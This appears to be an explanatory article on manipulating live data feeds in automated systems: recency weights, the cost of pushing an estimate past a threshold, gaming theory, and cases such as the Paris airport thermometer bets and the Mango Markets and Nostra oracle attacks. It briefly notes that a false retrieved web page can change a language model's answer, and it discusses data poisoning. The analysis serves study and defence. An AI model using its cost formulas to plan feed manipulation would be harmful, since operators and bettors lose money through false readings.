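# Manipulation of live data feeds in automated decision systems

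## How decision systems combine a trained model with live data

Many automated systems make decisions by combining a trained model with a live feed. The model is a formula or program whose settings come from past data. The live feed is a stream of readings that arrive while the system is in use, such as prices, sensor values, phone locations, clicks or web pages. Navigation apps, music services, advertising systems and lending programs that run on blockchains all depend on live feeds. Anyone who can influence the feed can therefore influence the system's decisions. Manipulating a live feed means deliberately changing what a system observes in order to change what it decides.

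### The travel-time example

Suppose a driver asks a navigation app how long a stretch of road will take. In past weeks, cars took 10 minutes at this hour. The phones on the road now are moving at a pace that implies 20. The app gives the live figure a weight of 0.7 and the historical figure the remaining 0.3, so its estimate is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 minutes.

The 0.7 is the recency weight, α, which is the share of an estimate that comes from the newest observation. The app would ignore today's traffic and return 10 if α were 0, and would ignore history and return 20 if α were 1. Some systems do use α = 1, such as a contract that settles automatically on one quoted price. These systems don't combine live data with anything else, so they show the effect of a manipulated reading on its own.

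Real estimators work in much the same way. *PAtt* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2026), a study from the South Korean internet company Naver, uses a baseline rule that takes a weighted average of live and historical speeds for each link, or short piece of road. The weights depend on when the car should reach the link, because current traffic is a poor guide to a road the driver will reach in an hour. On South Korean trips from 2024 and 2025, the rule was off by 12.1% on average, compared with 8.78% for a trained model that takes both kinds of speed as inputs. The estimate also depends on whether the rule averages speeds or times. On a 10-kilometre stretch, averaging speeds would turn the 17 minutes above into about 15.4.

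The value of α also usually varies within a system. According to Google's developer page *Roads Management Insights concepts*, predictions for short routes depend largely on current data, while predictions for the distant segments of longer routes and for roads with few live signals rely more on historical patterns.

A live reading can affect a decision in three ways: as an input to a fixed model, as an update to a running estimate, or as a new training example that changes the model.

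### A reading as an input to a fixed model

*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that Google put into service to predict arrival times from a map of connected road segments. For each segment, the model receives live speeds and travel times from the last 34 minutes, divided into two-minute windows. It also receives the average speeds and travel times for that time of day and day of the week over the past 17 weeks.

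In such a model, training determines how much each input counts, so nobody sets α by hand, and the weight can differ from road to road. The effective weight of a live reading is how much the prediction changes when the reading changes slightly (in calculus, the derivative of the prediction with respect to that reading). A reading affects predictions only while it is among the inputs. After 34 minutes it drops out of the live windows, leaving the model's parameters unchanged.

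Retrieved text is one form of live data for a language model. A program searches the web or a document store and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. The model then answers using both the added text and what it learned in training. A false page can change that answer without changing the model. If the program retrieves other pages for the next question, the false page does not affect the next answer.

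### A reading as an update to a running estimate

Other systems keep one number and revise it with each reading. The usual formula is the exponential average:

s_t = (1 − α)s_(t−1) + αx_t

Here x_t is the newest reading, s_(t−1) is the estimate before it arrived and s_t is the estimate after. Applying the formula repeatedly gives a reading that is j steps old a weight of α(1 − α)^j (Weisstein, *Exponential Smoothing*). With α = 0.7, the newest reading has a weight of 0.7, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.063. The weight of an old reading soon becomes very small, though it never reaches zero.

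The half-life, h, expresses the same setting more intuitively, as the number of steps after which a reading's weight has fallen by half. The documentation of pandas, a widely used Python library for data analysis, gives the conversion α = 1 − exp(−ln 2 / h), which rearranges to h = −ln 2 / ln(1 − α). The table applies both formulas to the travel-time example, with a running estimate that starts at 10 minutes and readings that are all 20 minutes from then on.

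| α | Half-life, in readings | Estimate after 1 reading | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| 1/2 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 17.0 | 19.1 | 20.0 |

The value 1/8 comes from *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson, Allman and colleagues, 2011), a standard that much of the internet depends on. It specifies how long a computer sending data by TCP, the protocol that checks whether packets have arrived, should wait for an acknowledgement before resending a packet. The sender keeps an exponential average of the round-trip time, with α = 1/8, and a second average, with a weight of 1/4, of how far the readings differ from the first. The waiting time is the first average plus four times the second, subject to a minimum. Bus operators have used the same idea. *Implementation of a Real Time Passenger Information System* (2012) describes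 a system that records how long buses take on each link and gives older observations less weight, so its predictions follow current traffic.

When an estimate's half-life is set as a number of readings, its length in minutes depends on how often readings arrive. If they arrive ten times as often, old readings lose their weight ten times as fast. Paxson and colleagues warn that when a sender takes several measurements per round trip, the recommended weights may retain too little history.

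The first step in the bottom row of the table is the same calculation as before, combining 10 and 20 to give 17 minutes. In the fixed blend, the historical figure is still 10, so if the next live reading is 10, the answer returns to 10 at once. The running estimate instead uses 17 as its new historical figure, so a live reading of 10 lowers it only to 12.1, and a second lowers it to 10.6.

### A reading as a training example

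Some systems go further and retrain the model on what they observe in use. This is online learning. In its simplest form, each new example changes the model's parameters θ by a small step:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

L measures the model's error on the new example, ∇L is the direction in which changing the parameters would increase that error fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The exponential average is the special case in which the model is a single number s and the error is (x − s)²/2. The update then changes s to s + η(x − s), which is the exponential average with α = η. A large model has no such simple half-life, because millions of parameters change together and one person's example can alter the predictions that other people receive.

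Retraining of this kind is common in commercial recommendation, according to *CS3* (2026), which describes a system that typically uses a displayed item and the user's response to update its parameters within an hour, often in about 30 minutes. *TAGR* (2026) reports continual training on streaming feedback in the live-stream advertising system of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, which serves more than 400 million users a day. Language models can learn this way too. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how the company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' responses to the model's work. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests.

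A single user action can serve as both live input to a model and training data for it. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender for the streaming service Yandex Music. When a listener plays or skips a track, the event is added to a live profile, which the model takes as input. The profile holds the listener's last 72 hours of activity, up to 1,000 events. The same event also goes into a training sample. An updated model is in service a median of 45 minutes after the event, and within an hour for 99% of events. A skip can therefore change what that listener hears next and, later, slightly change the model for all listeners.

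The live feed also affects the historical part of a travel-time estimate. Google says it uses the phone data behind its live speeds to build its historical traffic patterns over time. The 10 minutes in the example are an average of earlier live readings, so they are not an independent check on the 20 minutes.

### Why designers weight recent data

Decision systems use live data because conditions change. Lau (2020), in *Google Maps 101*, writes that historical patterns had been reliable for most of the 13 years in which Google Maps had provided traffic data. When lockdowns began in early 2020, traffic worldwide fell by up to half, and Google changed its models to give patterns from the last two to four weeks priority over older ones. Such a change gives recent data more influence. If all weeks count equally, the most recent week makes up about 6% of a 17-week average, 25% of a four-week average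 and 50% of a two-week average.

Even without manipulation, a high α makes the average noisier because it gives more weight to the latest reading. If the true value is steady and the readings' errors are independent, the variance of an exponential average settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of one reading. That is one fifteenth for α = 1/8 and more than half for α = 0.7. Older data can also contain patterns that a short window misses. In *Sona Technical Report*, extending the training data from one week of listening to eight raised the model's score from 0.18 to 0.25 on a measure of how many of the right tracks appeared in its first ten suggestions.

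Designers therefore choose α to balance noise against delay. This trade-off does not account for someone who changes the readings on purpose, although α also partly determines how much that person gains.

### Four kinds of control over a feed

People who manipulate a feed differ in what they control.

Some manipulators control only their own behaviour. A resident who wants less traffic in the street can drive along it very slowly with a phone on the dashboard. The phone reports the car's true speed.

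Others control the reports they send. Google Maps accepts reports of crashes and closed lanes from drivers, as Lau describes. A driver can report a crash that never happened, which gives the system false data without changing conditions on the road.

A third possibility is that someone controls the physical sensor, for example by warming a thermometer, covering a camera or attaching a fitness tracker to a dog. The device still works properly, but it no longer measures what the system's designer intended.

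The last kind is control of the channel, the path along which readings travel from the source to the system. Someone with this control can alter, delay or block readings that were correct when they left the sensor. Paxson and colleagues consider this for the TCP timer, where an attacker can make the sender wait too long by delaying packets or their acknowledgements, or too briefly by forging early acknowledgements. They doubt that either attack is worth much, since an attacker who can delay packets can often discard them. That judgement does not carry over to a feed where a wrong estimate moves money.

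### Gaming and countermoves

Manipulation by the person whom the system judges is usually called gaming. In *The Algorithm Game*, the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define gaming as a deliberate change in behaviour that alters the system's estimate of a key characteristic without altering the characteristic itself. The key characteristic is the quality that a lender or insurer cares about but cannot observe directly, such as future repayment or health. The lender or insurer estimates it from proxies, which are measurable features that have gone together with that quality in the past. Someone who buys carrots to influence an insurer's estimate but does not eat them is gaming, while someone who starts to exercise because an insurer collects fitness data is not, because that person's health improves.

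The definition requires intent, which excludes accidents and confusion, but it does not require malice. Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" neutrally and divide it into four types. Avoidance means staying out of the system's view, as smugglers do when they choose roads without checkpoints. Altered conduct means really changing one's behaviour to influence the proxy, as with the uneaten carrots. Altered input means giving a false report, such as understating income on a tax return. Obfuscation means flooding the system with misleading data, often as a protest. In 2016, for example, more than a million Facebook users checked in at the Standing Rock demonstrations amid rumours that police were using check-ins to identify protesters. The boundaries between the types are not sharp, and Bambauer and Zarsky concede that the tracker on the dog could count as either altered input or altered conduct.

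Designers can respond by adding proxies or randomness, changing the model often, relying on features that people find hard to change, collecting data from more sources, or revealing less about how the model works. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of American police guidelines for spotting drug couriers, which listed signs such as a single key on the key ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. Couriers who learn the list can carry more keys and clean the car. Police can then move their patrols to bridges, which are hard to avoid. Changing the model often is particularly relevant to live feeds, because machine-learning systems do this anyway when they retrain on fresh data. If that data comes from the people the system judges, their behaviour helps determine the new model.

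Whether gaming is wrong is a separate question. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) object in *Strategic Evaluation* that most models of gaming treat the evaluator's test as a fair measure of what society wants, even though the evaluator has interests of its own. In their example, a law firm favours applicants who know golf because golf is associated with a privileged background. A capable graduate who takes golf lessons to pass the interview defeats only the firm's purpose.

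The definition also fits some live feeds imperfectly. In credit scoring, gaming widens the gap between an applicant's estimated and true creditworthiness. But a driver who crawls along a street does slow its traffic, and a trader who buys heavily does raise the price, so the readings are accurate. The behaviour is manipulation only because of the reason for it.

### Drift and poisoning before deployment

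Drift is change in the data that nobody caused in order to affect the system. The 2020 lockdowns caused drift, as does a new bridge that empties an old road. Manipulation differs from drift in its cause and intent, which can't be determined from a single reading. A live reading of 20 minutes could come from a crash or from ten drivers who agreed to go slowly, and the combined estimate would be 17 minutes in both cases.

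Data poisoning means changing the examples a model learns from in order to change the model. An attacker who does this before deployment needs no further access, because the fault is already in the model when it enters service. An attacker who manipulates a live feed needs access while the system is running and, if the model is fixed, must keep sending false readings for as long as the effect is to last. The two attacks overlap in systems that keep learning in use, where an attacker can poison the model through the feed. They also overlap where the historical record is a moving average. False speeds that reach a navigation service, for example, act first as live readings and may then be included in the record of normal speeds for that road for the next 17 weeks.

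## Why the weight on recent data sets the gain from manipulation

In a system that keeps an exponential average, the recency weight α determines how far a false reading immediately moves the estimate and how quickly the error fades, but it does not change the total error over time. Some manipulators therefore gain much more when α is high than when it is low, while others gain about the same from either.

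### The effect of one false reading

Suppose someone raises a single reading by δ and leaves every later reading alone. Given the weights in an exponential average, the estimate rises by αδ at once, and after k more readings it is still too high by

α(1 − α)^k δ.

Adding up these errors over all steps gives

αδ[1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …] = αδ × 1/α = δ.

The total is δ for any α above 0. The table shows the error at each step when δ = 100.

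| Readings since the false one | Error with α = 0.5 | Error with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 9 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 3.5 |
| 20 | under 0.001 | 1.2 |
| Sum over all steps | 100 | 100 |

Over the first five steps, the fast system accumulates 97 of its 100 units of error and the slow system 41.

A plain average over a fixed window has the same property. If the window holds ten readings, a push of 100 to one reading raises the average by 10 for ten steps, a total of 100. The total equals the size of the push, δ, for any average whose weights add up to 1 and do not depend on the readings. Medians and trimmed means behave differently because a single extreme reading has little effect on them.

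The calculation also assumes that the false estimate does not affect later readings. If a navigation app sends drivers away from a road that only looks slow, the road empties and the next true readings are faster, which shortens the error. If a false price rise attracts real buyers, later prices rise too, and the total error exceeds δ.

### Crossing a threshold

Many decisions depend on whether an estimate crosses a fixed threshold. A lending program on a blockchain, for example, may sell a borrower's collateral once its estimated price falls below a limit. If a manipulator needs to move the estimate by 30, a single false reading is enough only if αδ is at least 30. The reading must therefore be off by at least 60 when α = 0.5 and by at least 300 when α = 0.1.

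A manipulator who can't produce such a large error can repeat a smaller one. If every reading is off by δ, the error after n readings is δ[1 − (1 − α)^n]. It reaches a threshold T once

n ≥ ln(1 − T/δ) / ln(1 − α).

With a push of δ = 100 and a threshold of T = 30, the system with α = 0.5 crosses the threshold on the first reading. With α = 0.1, the error grows from 10 to 19, 27.1 and 34.4, so the system crosses on the fourth reading. With α = 0.01, it takes 36 readings. A push of less than 30 never succeeds, however long it lasts, because the error can't exceed δ.

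Whether one large push is cheaper than several small ones depends on what pushes cost. If the cost is proportional to size, one reading is cheapest, because earlier pushes have partly faded by the time of the crossing. At α = 0.1, four equal pushes must each be 87, or 349 in total, compared with 300 for a single push. Large errors are often disproportionately hard to produce, however. If the cost rises with the square of the push, the manipulator does best to spread the effort over many readings and increase it towards the end. The lowest possible cost is then

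T² × (2 − α)/α,

which is 2,700 for α = 0.5 and 17,100 for α = 0.1. The slow system costs more than six times as much to move, although no single reading has to be off by more than 57. The cost varies inversely with α/(2 − α), the factor for ordinary noise, so a higher α makes the estimate noisier and cheaper to manipulate in exactly the same proportion.

The delay is in readings, not minutes, so someone who can submit readings from many devices could deliver the four false ones within seconds.

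### Who gains from a fast system

A high α helps a manipulator who needs the system's estimate to cross a threshold only once. For example, a trader whose contract settles on the noon price wants the largest possible error at noon and doesn't care about the price afterwards. The same push just before noon produces five times as much error in a system with α = 0.5 as in one with α = 0.1. A high α also helps anyone who wants to trigger an irreversible sale.

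Someone whose income follows the estimate over time is nearly indifferent to the value of α. Suppose a music service pays an artist each day in proportion to an estimate of the artist's popularity, and fake plays add 100 to one day's reading. The artist is eventually paid for 100 extra units at either α, though a low α delays the payment.

The delay matters if the artist is impatient. If a payment one day later is worth β times as much, the push is worth αδ/(1 − β(1 − α)). With β = 0.99, this is 99 for α = 0.5 and 92 for α = 0.1. With β = 0.9, the values are 91 and 53. An artist who expects the service to close the account after five days also prefers the fast system (α = 0.5), because 97 of the 100 units arrive before then.

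### Why volatile quantities need a high weight

A designer who worries about thresholds could choose a low α, but the estimate would then lag behind real changes. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy readings, gives the best weight when nobody is manipulating the feed.

Suppose the true value takes a random step between readings, and each reading has a random error. Let λ be the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the reading errors. As the Kalman filter runs, its weight on the newest reading settles at a constant K, the steady-state Kalman gain. From then on, the filter is an exponential average with α = K.

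To find K, measure every variance in units of the reading error's variance, and let P be the uncertainty about the true value just before a reading arrives. The best weight on the reading is K = P/(P + 1). The reading reduces the uncertainty to K, and the next random step raises it to K + λ. In the steady state this equals P again. Substituting gives the equation in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025), K² + λK − λ = 0, whose positive solution is

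K = (√(λ² + 4λ) − λ)/2.

| λ | K | Single false reading needed to move the estimate by 30 | Readings needed if each is off by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 3,015 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 315 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 111 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 60 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 49 | 1 |

If the true travel time on a road typically changes by 1 minute between readings and a reading is typically off by 10 minutes, λ is 0.01 and the best weight is about 0.095. If the true time also changes by 10 minutes, λ is 1 and the best weight is 0.62. Systems that track volatile quantities are therefore the most exposed to quick manipulation, and their designers have a good reason to put a high weight on recent data.

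Lowering the weight a long way makes the estimate much less accurate in such a setting. When λ = 1, the best filter's error variance is 0.62 times that of a single reading. Cutting α to 0.1 raises it to 4.3 times, much worse than using the latest reading alone. A more modest cut, to α = 0.5, raises it only to 0.67 times, about 8% above the minimum, and a manipulator then needs a false reading of 60 instead of 49.

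A filter that has just started is easier to move than the table suggests. If it begins with no information and λ = 0.01, its weight on the first reading is 1, on the second 0.50 and on the tenth still 0.13. According to *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, the filter takes longest to settle when λ is small. A new account or a newly listed asset can therefore be an easy target even where the long-run weight is low. If a system estimates λ from its own feed, someone can also raise K by making false changes persist for a while, because this makes the quantity look more volatile.

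### When observers expect the inflation

So far, the system has used its readings without correcting for manipulation. An operator who knows that people inflate their readings can subtract the expected amount. The economist Bengt Holmström's 1999 model of managers' careers explains why people may still inflate them.

In the model, neither the employers nor the manager knows the manager's ability, which drifts over time. Output in each period is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see output but not effort, and they pay a wage in advance, equal to the output they expect. They work out how much effort a manager in that position will choose, subtract it from output and treat the rest as a noisy measurement of ability. In the steady state, their estimate of ability is an exponential average of these measurements with α = K.

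An extra unit of effort is thus a push of δ = 1. It raises the next wage by α, the one after by α(1 − α), and so on. Let c(a) be the manager's cost of effort a, and let β again be the value of a payment one period later. The manager adds effort until the cost of one more unit equals its return:

c′(a*) = βα/(1 − β(1 − α)).

Holmström writes μ for 1 − α, so in his notation the right-hand side is β(1 − μ)/(1 − βμ). This equals the formula for the impatient artist with δ = 1, multiplied by β because the first payment comes a period later. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects several errors in Holmström's derivation and reaches the same condition.

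The employers know a* and subtract it, so they are not deceived, but the manager still can't safely stop. Economists call this situation signal jamming. If employers subtract 10 units and the manager makes no effort, output is 10 lower than they expected, and they attribute the shortfall to ability and luck. With α = 0.5, the next wage falls by 5.

The manager's effort depends on α in the same way as the artist's gain. If the cost is a²/2 and β = 0.9, the manager chooses an effort of 0.82 when α = 0.5 and 0.47 when α = 0.1. With β = 0.99, the efforts are 0.98 and 0.91. Patient people therefore inflate almost as much against a slow observer as against a fast one.

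Unlike a manager's effort, which at least produces something, fake plays don't produce any music. If every artist buys the same number, the service can subtract them and rank the artists correctly, but the artists have still spent the money.

This conclusion depends on the observers knowing how much to subtract. Holmström assumes everyone knows the manager's cost of effort. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim 2026) extends the model to several employees whose costs differ, but the costs are still public knowledge. An operator who can't see individual costs can subtract only an average, which overrates people who inflate more than average and underrates those who inflate less.

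### Committing to use less of the data

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study what a decision-maker should do about these hidden differences. In their model, each person has a true value v, which the operator wants to estimate, and a gaming ability g. The operator puts a weight b on the reading x, and the person responds by choosing

x = v + mbg,

where m measures how easily anyone can change the reading. A higher b makes manipulation more rewarding. Because g differs between people, it also makes x a worse guide to v.

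In the main numerical example, m and the variances of v and g equal 1, and v and g are uncorrelated. When people respond to a weight of b, a regression on the resulting data gives a best-fitting weight of 1/(1 + b²). An operator who fits the model before anyone games it finds a weight of 1. Once people respond to that weight, refitting gives 0.5. People then manipulate less, so the next refit gives 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. With repeated retraining, the weight settles at 0.68, where the fitted weight equals the weight in use.

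The best weight is lower, at 0.59. Frankel and Kartik divide the operator's average squared error into a part due to uninformative readings and a part due to using a weight that does not fit the data. Applying their formulas to the example gives these values:

| Weight b | Error from uninformative readings | Error from a poorly fitting weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores gaming) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
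| 0.68 (repeated retraining) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0 (ignores the data) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An operator who ignores gaming does no better here than one who ignores the data. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the total error by about 9%. A small cut in the weight improves the readings roughly in proportion to the cut, while the error from a poor fit grows only with the square of the cut, so some reduction always lowers the total error. Frankel and Kartik show that the benefit can be very large when people with low true values are much better at gaming. But when v and g are uncorrelated, the best weight is never less than about 0.79 times the retrained one, no matter how easily the data can be manipulated.

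The weight b in this model applies to any manipulable data, so the result applies to recent data when they are easier to change than old data, as they often are. In Frankel and Kartik's example, a credit score should rely relatively more on the length of a person's credit history, and less on how much of their available credit they are using now, if the history is harder to manipulate. A borrower can pay down a card shortly before applying for a loan but can't add ten years to their credit history.

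The argument depends on people differing in gaming ability. If everyone has the same g, manipulation adds the same amount to every reading. The operator can subtract it, as employers do in Holmström's model, and gains nothing by using less of the data. Frankel and Kartik give one exception, a test with a maximum score. If manipulation pushes many people to the maximum, their scores no longer distinguish them, even if they are equally good at gaming.

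The advice also assumes that the operator cares mainly about v. A school might partly want to measure gaming ability, because it thinks that skill at preparing for tests predicts later success. In the numerical example, the advice reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the quantity the school is trying to predict. It can also reverse for an employer who benefits from the extra effort. An operator who wants to spare people the burden of manipulation should lower the weight further.

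### Scores with a long memory

*Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2019) applies a similar argument directly to the weight on past data. A buyer deals with one firm after another, and each firm sets its price using a score that summarises noisy records of the buyer's earlier purchases. A large purchase raises later prices because it suggests that the buyer is willing to pay a lot, so a buyer who understands this buys less.

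Their earlier working paper, *Ratings-Based Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2017), describes how this works for scores in which the weight on a purchase declines exponentially with its age. Buyers with the highest willingness to pay reduce their purchases most, because they buy more units and so gain more from a lower price. Purchases then differ less between keen and reluctant buyers, so firms learn less from them.

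For any given behaviour by buyers, Bayes' rule determines how fast a score should discount old purchases. Bonatti and Cisternas find that firms learn more if the score discounts them slightly more slowly than that. With a longer memory, each purchase influences prices for longer, which gives buyers a reason to hold back. But the score also contains more out-of-date information, so firms adjust their prices less in response to it, and buyers have less reason to avoid large purchases. Near the Bayesian rate, the second effect is larger, so buyers reveal more about themselves, while the firms lose very little from the imperfect discounting.

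This does not follow from the push calculation alone, where a lower α only postpones the error. Here the firms know that the score is partly out of date, so they respond less to it.

The benefit has limits, because a score that hardly changes with new purchases gives firms almost no information. In the working paper, firms selling to groups with a very high average willingness to pay would prefer to have no information, since those buyers would then stop limiting their purchases. A better score for firms is also not necessarily worse for buyers. Bonatti and Cisternas find that buyers with a high average willingness to pay can benefit from data collection, because limiting their purchases lowers average prices.

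The pricing model and Frankel and Kartik's model rely on different kinds of hidden variation between people. In the pricing model, buyers all have the same means of lowering their scores but differ in how much they gain by doing so. That gain rises with the willingness to pay that firms are trying to measure.

### Whether the decision-maker can commit

Underusing data works only if people believe that the decision-maker will keep doing it. In Frankel and Kartik's example, an operator who uses the best weight of 0.59 collects data that a weight of 0.74 would fit better. An analyst trying to reduce prediction error would raise the weight, and an automatic retraining program would do so without anyone deciding to. People who expect this will manipulate more, and the weight ends up back at 0.68.

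Competition makes commitment harder. A bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses business to banks that use it fully, so Frankel and Kartik expect a competitive market to end up at the retrained weight. A large search engine or shopping platform has more freedom to commit, because website owners and sellers respond to its particular rules.

In the consumer-score model, commitment comes from keeping data away from the firms. An intermediary fixes how quickly the score discounts old purchases, and each firm sees only the current score. If firms could see the full purchase history, each would apply Bayes' rule and undo the extra weight on the past. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022), a summary of the research on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes a "cat and mouse" situation in which buyers try to hide while firms try to estimate their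 preferences.

Written rules are another way to commit. Yildirim cites company personnel policies and the US federal regulations on rating civil servants. But rules can change. The federal government traditionally prohibited forced distributions, which cap how many employees may receive each rating, and in 2026 it permitted them for the broader civil service.

An operator can also commit to a rule by updating it slowly. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) models a decision-maker and a population that both learn over time, one much faster than the other. People adapt to the rule as though it were fixed if the decision-maker updates more slowly than they do, but if it updates faster, they can choose their behaviour with its reaction in mind. Ride-hailing drivers have done this by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise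 fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logging back on.

Fast updating is sometimes better, however. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in one common kind of classification, where people can change their measured features but not their true category, both sides do better if the population moves first and the classifier responds. This is compatible with Frankel and Kartik's result, because they compare committing first with a situation in which neither side can commit, whereas Zrnic and colleagues compare it with letting the other side go first. Zrnic and colleagues also treat the population as choosing a single collective behaviour, which fits coordinated drivers better than a lone trader with a contract that settles at noon.

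## Distorting one reading at the moment it decides the outcome

When a contract settles on a single reading (α = 1), such as the temperature at one weather station or the price of bitcoin at the end of a five-minute period, any error in that reading passes into the result in full.

Suppose a manipulator holds N contracts that each pay $1 if they win. Let w₀ be the chance of winning if nobody interferes, w the chance after a push, and C the cost of the push, including any expected penalty. Pushing is worthwhile if

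N(w − w₀) > C.

The price of the contracts matters when the manipulator decides whether to buy them. It does not appear here because the manipulator has already paid it. If each contract costs p, the whole scheme makes money on average if N(w − p) > C. Contracts on unlikely outcomes are cheap, so they are attractive to anyone who can bring those outcomes about.

The effort needed to distort a reading often depends little on how much money is at stake. Warming a thermometer takes the same effort whether people have bet $100 or $1 million on its reading.

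### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket is a site where people bet on events by buying contracts that pay $1 or nothing. It offers daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris, and until April 2026 it settled them using readings from Météo-France, the national weather service, taken at its Charles de Gaulle airport station. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. Each jump set the day's highest temperature. On 15 April the reading had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity fell abruptly at about the same time.

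This station was an easy target because the contract settled on the daily maximum. A maximum depends only on the highest reading, so a few minutes of warm air at any time of day can decide the contract. An extra 5°C for 12 minutes would raise a 24-hour average by only 0.04°C.

One trader staked $119 on the 15 April contract and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those odds implied a probability of about 0.6%. The French analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the stake was 20 times the trader's usual bet and that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. The trader later deleted the account.

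Reports of the winnings on 6 April differ. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that one user won $14,000, while Euronews (2026) describes a profit of almost €30,000. People bet about $1.4 million in total on the two days' contracts, and each contract attracted more than double the usual volume.

Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that the complaint rested on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the sensor data. Users of online forums speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter. In late April, police were still investigating, and nobody had confirmed the cause or shown that the winning bettors had gone near the sensor.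 A bettor on 15 April could have seen the first spike and gambled on a second.

Polymarket began using the station at Paris-Le Bourget airport on 19 April. This removed a suspect sensor, but the contracts still depended on one station, and the change did not make its thermometer harder to warm. In July, the French gambling regulator ordered a block on the whole site. Pravda's *Francúzsko nariadilo zablokovať prístup k platforme Polymarket* (2026) cites as reasons the risk of heavy losses for users and the possibility of manipulated bets. 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026) reports that in August Polymarket announced it was challenging the block in court. That dispute is separate from the police inquiry.

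Someone who distorts a public reading to win a small bet can also mislead people who have no connection with the bet. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist and one of the people who reported the anomaly, was watching the station because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically under certain weather conditions.

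### Loans against a thinly traded token

An asset's price can be easy to move if few people trade it. Blockchain lending programs are exposed to this because they let people borrow against tokens and rely on a data feed, called an oracle, for the tokens' price. If that price is far too high, a borrower can take out much more than the tokens would sell for and never repay. The borrower's profit is the value of the loan minus what they spent on buying the tokens and raising their price.

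The best-known case is Mango Markets, a trading and lending program on the Solana blockchain. On 11 October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg used one account to sell a large quantity of futures on MNGO, the program's own token, to a second account he also controlled. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges whose prices fed the program's oracle. The price rose more than tenfold within an hour. Mango Markets counted the second account's paper profit as collateral, which let Eisenberg withdraw cryptocurrency that prosecutors valued at about $110 million. He later returned about $67 million.

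A federal jury in New York convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, set aside the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he told Mango Markets anything false. Loans were automatic, and borrowers did not have to promise anything. Eisenberg's purchases had also raised the actual price, so the oracle was reporting what people were paying at the time. Laws that require a false statement are hard to apply to this kind of manipulation.

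Nostra, a lending program on the Starknet blockchain, lost about $3.5 million in a similar way in September 2026. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the company's statement and security firms' analyses. The attacker first spent several months buying Nostra's own token, NSTR, whose entire circulating supply was worth only about $550,000. The attacker then created a new trading pool, a program that holds two tokens and sets a price between them, and put in a small amount of a bitcoin-backed token. A small purchase in this pool raised its quoted price for NSTR from a fraction of a cent to just over $99.

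A price-tracking site appears to have picked up the new pool's quote of $99, which then reached Nostra's oracle. The oracle already had a sound quote of a fraction of a cent from another source, less than 11 minutes old. It gave the two about equal weight, and their average is just under $50. The false quote was more than ten thousand times too high, so halving the error still left the price far too high. One researcher estimated that the program valued NSTR at 8,306 times its true price. At that multiple, the tokens backing the loan, really worth about $421, would count as about $3.5 million.

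Nostra had some warning. In March 2025 it had paused borrowing against two other tokens after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and it admitted at the time that it had no fallback source. Pragma, the company behind the oracle, says it had told Nostra that the NSTR feed was high-risk. A rule that stopped lending whenever two quotes differed by a factor of ten would have blocked the loan.

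There is some evidence that thieves have turned from manipulating price feeds to exploiting other weaknesses. Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*, reports on a study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger of 72 attacks that took $1.211 billion between February 2020 and July 2024. All of them used flash loans, which briefly give an attacker a sum large enough to distort a price. These loans need no collateral because the blockchain transaction is cancelled unless the borrower repays within it. Hall and Stieger sorted the attacks into those that manipulated a price feed and those that exploited a flaw in a program's logic. Logic flaws accounted for 28% of flash-loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that.

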